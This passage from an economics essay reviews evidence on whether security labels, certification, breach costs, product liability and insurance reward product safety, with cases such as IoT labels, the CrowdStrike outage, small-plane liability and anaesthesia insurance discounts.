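Premium features, such as sharper pictures or longer battery life, multiplied the odds by nearly 12, so most labels mattered much less than what the device could do. The exceptions were the two information labels for good practices, which people valued about as much as premium features, except on televisions. In the other cases where a label added value, it was worth 40% as much as premium features on average. For a £100 camera, whose premium features were worth £48 to participants, that would be about £19.

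These are stated preferences, though the researchers tried to limit exaggeration by warning participants about it in advance.

Another British survey asked 971 people how much more they would pay for a device with either 50% or 90% fewer security incidents, such as viruses or lost data. The average extra amount ranged from 14% of the price for a television to 62.5% for a router. People offered the 90% reduction did not name significantly higher amounts than people offered 50%. Each person saw only one of the two figures, so they could not easily compare them, but shoppers in a store don't see the alternatives laid out neatly either. If real buyers behave this way, a maker can earn something by offering a more secure device, but making it much more secure would add very little to that.

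*Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) is the best attempt to answer this question with real money. The researchers recruited 180 Americans who were interested in buying a smart device and offered them discount coupons for a model priced at $60. A participant might choose between $35 off a speaker with no security updates and $20 off one with automatic updates. Taking the second offer meant giving up $15 for the updates. Each participant made a series of such choices, and the researchers said they would honour one picked at random, so anyone who exaggerated how much they valued security risked getting a worse deal.

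The coupons were fake, because the new model did not exist. Everybody received $10 and an explanation afterwards. The deception doesn't invalidate the result as long as participants believed the offer when they made their choices, but it means that nobody bought anything.

In the first stage, 130 people valued one feature at a time. They valued getting automatic updates instead of none at about $12 more than a minor change in data use, which they valued at almost nothing. They agreed that a two-step login was safer than a simple password, but they found it a nuisance and would not pay more for it. About a third preferred manual updates to automatic ones, some because they didn't trust companies to change a device they owned. So a maker that adds the most effective protection may earn less than one that adds weaker protection that people like.

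In the second stage, 50 people compared speakers with complete labels covering five features. Emami-Naeini and colleagues estimated that they would pay

- $38.36 more for the most protective label than for the least protective one;
- $33.63 more for the most protective label than for no information;
- $22.83 less for the least protective label than for no information.

A premium of more than half the speaker's price is hard to believe as a forecast of sales. The speakers were otherwise identical, and participants had just answered questions about what each line of the label meant. The researchers dropped people who answered incorrectly, but real shoppers would make many more mistakes. In the first stage, 60% misread "no access control", usually as a good thing, because they thought it meant the manufacturer had no control over the device. Three of the five features also concerned privacy,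 such as whether the maker shares data, so the premium isn't all for security.

The figures are also inconsistent. If the best label is worth $33.63 more than no label, and no label is worth $22.83 more than the worst label, the gap between best and worst should be $56.46, not $38.36. The price list stopped at $45, which may have cut off the highest answers, and the sample of 50 people was small.

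Even a small fraction of the measured premium could cover a manufacturer's labelling costs. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite estimates that labelling costs between $4,000 and, for large device companies, $700,000. If the true premium over an unlabelled device is a tenth of the measured one, or $3.36, the manufacturer would recover $4,000 after about 1,200 sales and $700,000 after about 208,000. A popular speaker could sell that many, but this calculation leaves out the cost of making the speaker more secure.

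### Why a careless maker prefers no label

The last of the three results is the most important. Participants preferred a device they knew nothing about to one whose label showed weak practices. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* quotes Emami-Naeini calling this "a big surprise".

Autor's argument about full disclosure holds only if buyers ask why a label is missing. But 15 of the 50 participants wrote that they would assume an unlabelled device was much like the others on the market.

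Under a voluntary scheme, a maker with poor security will leave the label off, because buyers would pay about $23 less for its speaker if it were labeled honestly. A maker with good security still has a reason to join, because buyers will pay more for its speaker with a label than without one. A voluntary label can therefore reward good security without doing much to expose bad security, which is why Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend making labels compulsory.

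The British experiment gives only partial support. Grade G made a camera less attractive than having no label, and lowered what people would pay for the four devices by £3 to £12. But the information label for weak practices, which told people that the maker shared their data and would soon stop supporting the device, still doubled the odds of a sale. The results probably differ because the Americans saw the good and bad labels side by side, while each British participant saw only one version, so those shown the weak one had nothing better to compare it with. Shoppers may need to compare labels to recognise a bad one, and they won't see bad labels in a voluntary scheme that careless makers avoid.

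When hardly any device has a label, it's reasonable for buyers to assume that an unlabelled one is average. If most careful makers joined the scheme, unlabelled devices would be less secure than labelled ones, and buyers might eventually notice. A scheme with low uptake may never attract enough makers for this to happen.

Designers of a security label also have to decide how much information to put on it. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 people, who at first expected the more detailed labels to be more helpful. After they used the labels to compare products, their preferences shifted towards the simpler ones. Car buyers similarly responded to the Top Safety Pick award but not to the test results behind it.

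### Labels in use: Singapore and the United States

Singapore started its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020. *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, by Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb, describes the scheme's four levels. Level 1 covers the three most basic of 13 European security provisions, and Levels 2 to 4 cover all 13. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that they meet Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 adds tests by an independent laboratory, and at Level 4 the laboratory also tries to break into the device.

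By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers*, a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). It isn't clear how much of this labelling was voluntary, because every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1, and the latest entries that month in the official register, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, were all routers. The register listed only 516 products, perhaps because labels expire after three years.

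Singapore's government has since decided that Level 1 is too weak for routers. It will require Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT, a Chinese telecommunications research institute. It is also considering the same rule for internet cameras, according to *Singapore outlines wholistic plan to strengthen cybersecurity framework*, a note by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Mirai hijacked both kinds of device. If buyers had rewarded the higher levels strongly enough, the government would have had less need to require Level 2.

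Singapore judges its labelling scheme by the number of labelled products, their movement to higher levels and public awareness, according to an article in Cybersecurity Magazine. Those measures show whether manufacturers take part, but not whether a labelled camera sells better or at a higher price than an unlabelled one.

Manufacturers might still want the label to save on paperwork abroad, even if no customer looks at it. Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, Britain and Japan to recognise one another's schemes, so a manufacturer can reuse some of its work in several countries.

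The American scheme, the US Cyber Trust Mark, has no results yet. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rules in 2024. The label is voluntary and includes a code that shoppers can scan for details (FCC, *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things*, 2024). Duke Today had expected it in stores as early as 2024.

The FCC paused the Cyber Trust Mark programme in June 2025 because the company leading it, UL Solutions, was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*). UL Solutions withdrew that December, and the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance in April 2026. In October, Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, said she hoped labelled products would reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products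 reach shoppers within a year*).

At the end of October, the FCC had not yet settled the mark's security requirements or tests, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The FCC had also declined to protect participants from lawsuits, so a company that uses the mark to advertise its security could be sued if the device fails. A manufacturer has to weigh that risk against a sales advantage that nobody has measured.

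The FCC is also deciding how often makers must renew the mark. A committee of interested parties proposed every five years, to spare manufacturers the burden, while FCC staff prefer three. The staff worry that five years could leave consumers with outdated protection, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a Nextgov story. Frequent renewal makes the mark more informative but more expensive, which could put off some of the careful firms that a voluntary scheme needs.

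Buyers may not notice how strict a labelling scheme is. Chiang and colleagues showed 179 Americans a picture of a boxed smart speaker, with or without a label, and described the programme behind the label. People worried less about a speaker with a label, but the researchers found no significant difference between a label that the maker awarded itself on its own evidence and one that required an independent audit. With about 26 people in each of seven groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and nobody compared the two kinds of label directly. If the result holds up, the cheaper label reassures buyers as much as the audited one, so manufacturers have little commercial reason to pay for an audit. Britain and the European Union have instead set legal minimum requirements for connected products.

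### What certificates do for business sellers

Companies that buy software are better placed than shoppers to judge its security. They can send a supplier a long questionnaire, hire experts to read the answers and refuse to sign until satisfied. Most also ask for standard third-party assessments. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a supplier's controls, such as who can see customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company's system for managing information security meets that international standard. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies.

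The main reward for security certification is access to buyers who require it. A supplier without FedRAMP approval generally can't sell a cloud service to a federal agency, and many corporate buyers won't consider a supplier without a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Suppose a small software firm spends $300,000 on certification and earns a 20% margin on its contracts. To recover the cost, it needs $1.5 million of business that it would otherwise have lost, which one large customer might provide. Certification can therefore be a good investment even if no buyer pays more for certified software.

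When buyers require a certificate to bid, as with AS9100 for aircraft parts, suppliers are rewarded for meeting the standard but not for exceeding it, because buyers then choose among certified bidders on price and features. It is hard to tell whether certification also lets suppliers charge more, because business contracts are usually confidential and the firms that get certified tend to be larger and better run to begin with.

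ISO 27001 certification covers how a company manages security, but a well-managed company can still ship software with a serious flaw. The supplier normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and has some freedom to decide which parts of its business the audit covers. Buyers can see these limits if they read the whole report, but those who only check that the supplier has a certificate give it no reason to pick a demanding auditor.

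The company TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display to visitors. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using the results of a service that checked websites for spam and harmful downloads. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones.

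Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the sellers with the most to hide were the keenest to join. A famous shop gained little from the seal because visitors already trusted it, while an obscure site that planned to spam its visitors gained a lot, and TRUSTe's checks were too light to keep it out. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American business association, did not attract the wrong sellers in this way. Certification has this problem when bad firms can easily get a seal and buyers can't tell it from a stricter one.

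Website seals from that period were much flimsier than a SOC 2 audit, so certified software companies are not necessarily worse than others. But the consumers Chiang and colleagues studied met the second of Edelman's conditions, because both kinds of label reassured them equally. Established labels can also be easy to get. Chiang and colleagues note that GAO investigators obtained the government's Energy Star label for fake products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock.

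### What a breach costs the company

Buyers who can't recognise good security in advance might still punish a failure. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021), studied attacks on American listed companies that became public between 2005 and 2017. The company's shares had an abnormal return of roughly −1% over three days when the attackers took customers' financial details, such as card numbers, but no significant loss otherwise.

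A 1% loss is similar to what an airline's shares lose after a fatal crash, and amounts to $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. Kamiya and colleagues found that the fall in value was much larger than the direct costs of the attack, such as investigations and legal penalties, and that sales growth later slowed at large firms and retailers. This is better evidence of customers' reactions than most event studies offer, because it includes sales as well as share prices.

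However, the study mostly covered companies that held customers' data, rather than companies that made security products. A shop's customers can easily go to another shop. The study also covered only attacks that became known. If the company that lost the data was using another firm's faulty software, the public may never learn the supplier's name.

### CrowdStrike after the outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work, and CrowdStrike's name became widely known. No attacker was involved. The product customers had paid for to protect them had caused the damage, so they knew whom to blame.

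Investors expected the outage to hurt CrowdStrike badly. Its shares fell 11% on the first day and had lost more than a third of their value by early August, but they recovered within about six months. Few customers left. CrowdStrike told investors that its gross retention was above 97% in the quarter that ended in October 2024, down about half a percentage point from the quarter before. It was still about 97% a year after the outage.

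The retention figure somewhat understates the company's losses, because it counts only the revenue lost when customers leave altogether, not when they stay but spend less. To persuade customers to stay after the failure, CrowdStrike gave them extra products and flexible terms, which amounted to a discount. It expected this to reduce revenue by about $30 million, or about 3% of sales, in each of the next two quarters.

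Switching costs are the obvious explanation. The software runs on every machine a customer owns. To replace it, the customer has to test a rival product, install it everywhere, retrain its security staff and perhaps pay for two products at once until the old contract ends. Staying is reasonable unless the rival is safer by enough to justify all this. If K is the cost of switching, L the loss from another outage, and q the chance of one over the length of the new contract, the customer gains from leaving only when

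(q with CrowdStrike − q with the rival) × L > K.

A hypothetical customer with 10,000 computers would pay $1 million to switch to a rival, at $100 per computer. If another outage would cost it $20 million, switching would make sense only if the rival were at least five percentage points less likely to cause one. A single past outage is weak evidence of a difference that large. If cyber insurance covered part of the loss, the difference would have to be larger still.

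Customers might also have stayed for reasons other than switching costs. CrowdStrike promised to test its updates better and release them in stages, and a company that has just had a disaster may well be more careful than its rivals. Competing products also run deep inside the operating system, so they could fail in a similar way. Customers buy the software to stop attackers, and the outage did not show that it does this badly. We can't tell from the retention rate alone whether customers felt trapped or had decided that the product was still the best.

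New customers are a better test, because they have no CrowdStrike software to remove and are closer to Spence's marginal buyer. CrowdStrike's revenue was growing 32% a year in the quarter of the outage and 20% the following spring. Growth was already slowing before July 2024, as it usually does when a company gets bigger, and the discounts account for some of the rest of the slowdown. But if the outage drove away buyers who had not yet signed a contract, that would reduce revenue growth without changing the retention rate.

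## Does legal liability make products safer?

In the United States, someone injured by a defective product can sue the maker under product liability law, so a maker may have to pay for a failure even if it keeps its customers. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) estimates that people filed about 79,000 such cases in 2006. In principle, the threat of these lawsuits gives makers a reason to be careful even when buyers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

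### How liability should work, and how it fails

*Products Liability* (Geistfeld, 1997) sets out the standard model. As in Savage's model of airlines, a maker should keep spending on safety until one more dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm, but here the harm is the injury to the buyer, not the cost to the firm. If buyers know the risk, they add the expected cost of injury to the price when they compare products, and competition pushes makers to the right level of safety spending without lawsuits. If buyers underestimate what safety spending achieves, makers spend too little. A maker that has to pay for injuries has the right incentive even if its customers know nothing about the risk.

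Suppose a heater injures two in every 10,000 owners, each injury costs $100,000, and a better valve would halve the risk for $6. The valve would prevent an average of $10 of harm per heater. A maker that pays for every injury will therefore fit it, while a maker that pays for none will fit it only if buyers will pay at least $6 more for the heater.

The incentive weakens if injured owners don't collect damages. If only half of them sue, the valve saves the maker $5 per heater, so leaving it out is cheaper. If half of those who sue then fail to prove that the heater caused the injury, the saving drops to $2.50. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm to those who win, but they would have to know what share of victims never collect.

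Larger awards don't make a firm more careful if it can't pay them. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster and could eliminate that risk for $5 million. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected harm. But a company with only $200 million in assets is judgment-proof against the other $800 million, so the precaution saves it only $2 million in expected losses, and it does better by taking the risk.

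### Does product liability add anything?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. Regulators watch these products closely, and news of a defect spreads quickly and reduces sales. Lawsuits therefore add only the safety that buyers and regulators would not have produced without them. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together also spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

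In the heater example, the valve is worth $4 more than it costs. Heaters with the valve still cause an average of $10 of harm each. If every injured owner sued and recovered the full loss, legal costs would exceed $10 per heater, over twice the net benefit of the valve. If the maker would have fitted the valve anyway, society would bear those costs and get no extra safety.

Polinsky and Shavell support this with studies of three products whose makers faced many more lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s:

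- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had before.
- John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. In five case studies of vehicle defects, he concluded that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement, though it sometimes brought one sooner.
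- Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed the same.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that these studies examine only the effect of adding strict liability to negligence. Under negligence, the older rule, a maker pays only if it was careless. From the 1960s, American courts added strict liability, which makes firms pay for injuries from defective products even without proof of carelessness. None of the studies examines what happens when injured customers can't sue at all, although Polinsky and Shavell's argument would apply to negligence claims too.

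This objection is correct, and it greatly weakens the case for abolishing product liability. If liability costs rise almost ninefold and planes get no safer, the additional lawsuits probably achieved little, perhaps because manufacturers were already taking every precaution that the threat of a negligence suit could prompt.

Goldberg and Zipursky also object that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. Much of what makes a plane safe also keeps it in the air, so manufacturers would work on safety even without liability. Biology limits how far a manufacturer can redesign a vaccine. Polinsky and Shavell concede that market forces and regulation may be stronger for the products in these studies than for the average widely sold product.

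The two sides agree that lawsuits can uncover a danger and alert the press and regulators to it, but Goldberg and Zipursky give this more weight. Graham concluded from his case studies that carmakers had responded mainly to regulators and to concern for their reputations, as when Ford redesigned the Pinto's fuel tank after widely publicised fires. But he also noted that lawsuits generate bad publicity, so some of what looks like market pressure may result from lawsuits.

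Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a 1983 study in which executives of large firms said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it rarely indicated what to change. Polinsky and Shavell leave out such studies because they do not measure accidents. Executives may not report their motives accurately, but accident totals can also mislead, because defective products cause only a fraction of all accidents and a real improvement could easily be too small to see.

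Evidence from other industries suggests that a product's sales volume is a poor guide to how well market forces keep it safe. Hospitals bought huge numbers of ordinary syringes and were slow to switch to safer ones, partly because nurses bore much of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell could accept this example, since they see a stronger case for liability when the victims are not the firm's customers. Home cameras are harder for them to explain, because they are also widely sold and the owner is often the victim, yet buyers can hardly judge their security.

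### Small planes after 1994

Better evidence comes from the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended makers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. Before then, a maker of small aircraft could face a lawsuit over any plane it had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. Makers had designed these planes decades earlier and could do little to change them. Any sudden change in accidents when the people who flew and maintained a plane could no longer claim against its maker therefore had to come from those people.

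The economists followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. After adjusting for each plane's model, age and year of manufacture, they estimated that the law reduced the annual chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The fall was almost the same size for planes that turned 18 in the years after the law passed. When the economists reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. The estimate rose to 13.6% in the published version of the study, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

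Owners seem to have flown less and more carefully. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low base. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at crashes that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, assuming that careful and careless pilots were equally likely to have them. In these crashes, the pilots of exempt planes were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan. Their planes were also about 14% more likely to have been inspected within the past year. This fits moral hazard, since owners took more care once they bore more of the loss.

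Few pilots are likely to have risked their lives because someone could sue the manufacturer afterwards, so Helland and Tabarrok expected the law to prevent mostly minor accidents. Their 2008 draft found a fall only in those. But minor accidents were 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce an 11% drop in total accidents, and Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought that was too much. The draft also suggested that the law would have prevented 58 deaths a year, although it found no fall in serious accidents. The published version found fewer serious accidents of the kinds that pilots can control. In both versions, some of the improvement comes from people flying less, because the study counts accidents per plane rather than per hour flown.

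The study can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had made new planes safer. The 1994 law probably weakened that incentive only slightly, because makers remained liable for a plane's first 18 years. If a maker discounts future costs at 8% a year, a dollar of damages 18 years away is worth 25 cents today. Liability for a plane built in 1940 may encourage the maker to issue warnings, but it can't improve the original design.

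Liability may even have made flying more dangerous by making new planes more expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small planes to the rise in liability costs between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over 1981–2000. Lawsuits probably don't explain the whole fall in sales, since a recession and high interest rates also hurt demand in the early 1980s. But Cessna started making small planes again soon after the 1994 law limited manufacturers' liability. Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the law, even though it limited their own members' right to sue.

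### Implant makers lose their suppliers

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, facing a large number of lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

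The company that designed the implant couldn't pay, so, unusually, the claims moved to DuPont, which had only supplied a material. DuPont could not have made the joint safer, but it could, and did, stop supplying makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

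Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, since inventors might have abandoned these for other reasons. After Vitek's bankruptcy, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to suppliers abroad. Patients' fear of implants might explain part of the overall drop, but probably not this difference, because it should have affected foreign firms too. FDA approvals of new implants also fell relative to those of other devices.

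The researchers value the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out the injuries those devices might have caused, so it is not the net cost of the lawsuits. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The delay makes it hard to tell how much of the recovery the exemption caused.

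Liability does not usually seem to have a large effect on innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large American firms in the 1980s, which found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, though this may be because firms that do a lot of research sell riskier products. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found that medical device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors then had less use for devices that prevent injuries. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), they found that lawsuits over a type of device led both the firms sued and their competitors to introduce fewer new products of that type. The effect did not spread to other types, and patenting did not slow.

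The Vitek case was unusual because a supplier had a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain from the market. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where many small firms may depend on a few large suppliers.

### Lawsuits and fines against airlines

*Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* (Funari, 2011), a Michigan State University dissertation, compared the effects of lawsuits and regulators' fines on 98 American passenger airlines from 1990 to 2006. The airlines averaged about 1.5 injuries per quarter. An airline that faced ten more federal lawsuits than usual in one quarter had about one fewer injury in the next quarter and roughly half an injury fewer in the quarter after that. FAA fines had no such effect, and neither lawsuits nor fines reduced the combined number of accidents and minor incidents.

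Funari concludes that lawsuits may be the better way to prevent injuries, but chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose an airline has one crash in 60 quarters, which injures 30 people, and ten of them sue in the following quarter. Because crashes are rare, the airline has no injuries in that quarter or the next. Its average over the whole period is half an injury per quarter, so the quarter after the lawsuits has half an injury fewer than average, even if the airline has changed nothing. The study compares each airline with its own average, so it is open to this error. The study also found no fall in accidents and incidents, which is another reason for doubt, and Funari had no data on lawsuits in state courts.

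The result for fines is uncertain for a different reason. The FAA inspects airlines more closely if it thinks they are risky, so fines may be correlated with later accidents even if they make airlines safer. But most fines were too small to matter much. The average was about $25,000, and more than half were below $10,000. When the FAA announced a fine, the airline's shares did not move significantly compared with other airlines' shares, even when the fine was over $1 million.

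Shares across the industry fell by 0.06% to 0.09%, far less than an airline's own shares usually lose after a fatal crash. Funari interprets this fall as a deterrent for the whole industry. It's a weak one, because an airline that follows the rules loses as much as one that breaks them.

### When liability helps

Liability is most likely to make a product safer when the maker controls the danger and buyers overlook it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a lawnmower shield that stops the blades from throwing stones. Buyers may not realise how useful it is, and a regulator may not think to require it, but a maker that expects to pay for the injuries has a reason to fit it. The cause of such an injury is obvious, so the victim can win in court more easily. None of the accident studies covers a product like this, so the claim that liability makes manufacturers more careful rests mostly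 on theory and on what executives have said.

When users control much of the risk, the prospect of compensation may lead them to take less care. Liability then reduces accidents only if the maker's extra care prevents more of them than the users' carelessness causes. Old planes are an extreme case, because the maker could do almost nothing about their design. Helland and Tabarrok caution against applying their result widely, since aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have unusually good information about safety.

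A firm will leave a market if it expects lawsuits to cost more per unit than it can earn. It can try raising its price first, but DuPont would have had to charge many times more for five cents' worth of polymer, and its customers would have had to agree about the risk to pay that. New products may be especially vulnerable. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts find them harder to assess than existing ones, so a product that is safer overall may fail because its dangers are unfamiliar. Withdrawal is right when a product does more harm than good, as Vitek's jaw joint probably did, but DuPont's new policy applied to all permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers.

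## Do insurers make their customers safer?

Companies that fear lawsuits usually buy insurance, so the risk of a large award affects them mainly through their premiums. A company has less reason to prevent an accident if its insurer will pay for it, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. But the insurer loses money on every accident, so it may push its customers to take precautions they would otherwise have skipped.

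In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often know more about a risk than the government does, and that competition makes them use that knowledge. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win customers. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, describes insurers that send engineers to inspect landfills, review product designs and refuse to pay customers who lied on their applications. Car insurers often took 20% off the premium of an owner who fitted LoJack, a transmitter for tracing stolen cars. LoJack also deters thefts of other people's cars, so an insurer that covers many cars gains more from it than the owner does. Insurers also pay for research that no single customer would fund, such as IIHS's crash tests.

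### When insurance beats no insurance

Suppose a factory has a 2% chance each year of a fire that would do $1 million of damage to its neighbours, and sprinklers would halve that chance for $6,000 a year. The sprinklers would prevent $10,000 of expected damage a year, so an uninsured owner who had to pay for the damage would fit them. An owner with full insurance, at one price for everybody, would save nothing by fitting them. If the insurer takes $8,000 a year off the premium of any factory with sprinklers, the owner gains $2,000 a year by installing them. The insurer also gains $2,000, because its expected claims fall by $10,000.

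The discount only brings the owner back to the decision an uninsured owner would have made, which is the main objection to treating insurers as regulators. If insurance made the customer careless, an insurer that restores some of the lost care has not made anybody safer than they would have been without insurance. The best-known proponents of this objection are the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose work Trout draws on.

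To do better than that, the insurer has to correct a problem that existed before the customer bought insurance. For example, an owner with only $300,000 to lose would save just $3,000 a year in expected losses by fitting the sprinklers, so he wouldn't fit them. If the law requires him to carry $1 million of cover, the same $8,000 discount makes the sprinklers worthwhile. Insurance then makes the factory safer than liability alone would. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, calls this a net regulatory effect. He thinks insurance can also help when managers are overconfident about rare disasters.

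The insurer also has to check that the sprinklers are there. They save $4,000 more than they cost, so if inspections cost more than $4,000 a year, nothing is left to share. This is one reason insurers give more attention to large customers than to small ones. Competition can also discourage insurers from spending on safety. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that after one insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower premium.

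### Leaking fuel tanks

The clearest evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from underground tanks at American petrol stations. Many states run public funds that pay to clean up leaks. When Michigan ended its fund, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, who gave them a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimated that the switch reduced costly leaks by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. The average cleanup costs $125,000, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*, which implies a saving of at least $375 million.

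This is good evidence that pricing by risk reduces moral hazard. But the study compares private insurance with a public scheme that also paid for leaks, so it does not show that there were fewer leaks than there would have been without insurance, which is what Abraham and Schwarcz would want to see.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) makes that more plausible. It concludes that insurance can bring small firms to the efficient level of care when fines do not. Fines can fail because a small firm, like the factory owner with $300,000, can escape the full cost by declaring bankruptcy.

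Car insurance provides similar evidence. Trout describes an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring began.

### How anaesthesia became cheaper to insure

Supporters of regulation by insurance often cite the role of malpractice insurers in anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s malpractice costs were rising at Harvard's hospitals, whose doctors bought cover from an insurer owned by the Harvard medical community. The insurer covered more than 5,000 doctors, so it could see patterns in rare accidents that a single hospital would miss.

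*Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (Holzer, 1989) reports that Harvard's anaesthetists adopted standards for monitoring patients in 1985, based partly on 13 years of the specialty's insurance losses. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards the next year, which required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout and keep checking the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature.

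Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, describe a review of cases from nine Harvard hospitals that were reported to a liability insurer between 1976 and 1988. In more than a million operations, the reviewer found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia. Eight were preventable accidents in which staff had failed to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen.

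Two devices can warn of this kind of failure. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, measures the oxygen in the patient's blood, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in their breath. Insurers around the country began to encourage anaesthetists to use both. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists the insurers' terms, including those below.

| State | What the insurer asked for | Premium discount |
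|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Use both monitors and document it | 20% |
| Louisiana | Use a pulse oximeter (compulsory) | 20% |
| Texas | Follow the ASA standards | 6% in 1987, later 25% |
| Kansas | Follow the ASA standards | 25% |
| Colorado | Follow safety guidelines (voluntary) | None |

Massachusetts had one of the earliest schemes. From 1987, anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards and used both monitors where appropriate got a discount of 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy. The state's malpractice insurer also moved them to lower risk classes. By July 1990, their premium had fallen from $24,268 to $17,219 before the discount and about $13,800 after it, a total drop of 43%. At Harvard, Holzer reported that in 1989 anaesthetists would pay half of what their 1985 risk class would have cost them.

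Some of the fall in premiums had nothing to do with anaesthesia, because insurers in some places were cutting rates for all doctors. But in Massachusetts, premiums for anaesthetists who followed the standards also fell relative to other doctors' premiums. Their risk class, which compares a specialty's rate with the lowest rate for any specialty, went from five times the lowest rate to three times.

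The 20% discount in Massachusetts, worth about $3,400 a year to each anaesthetist in 1990, was a market reward for safety, though it came from insurers rather than patients. Patients could hardly have provided the same incentive, since few choose their anaesthetist or know what equipment is in the operating theatre.

### Did the monitors prevent the injuries?

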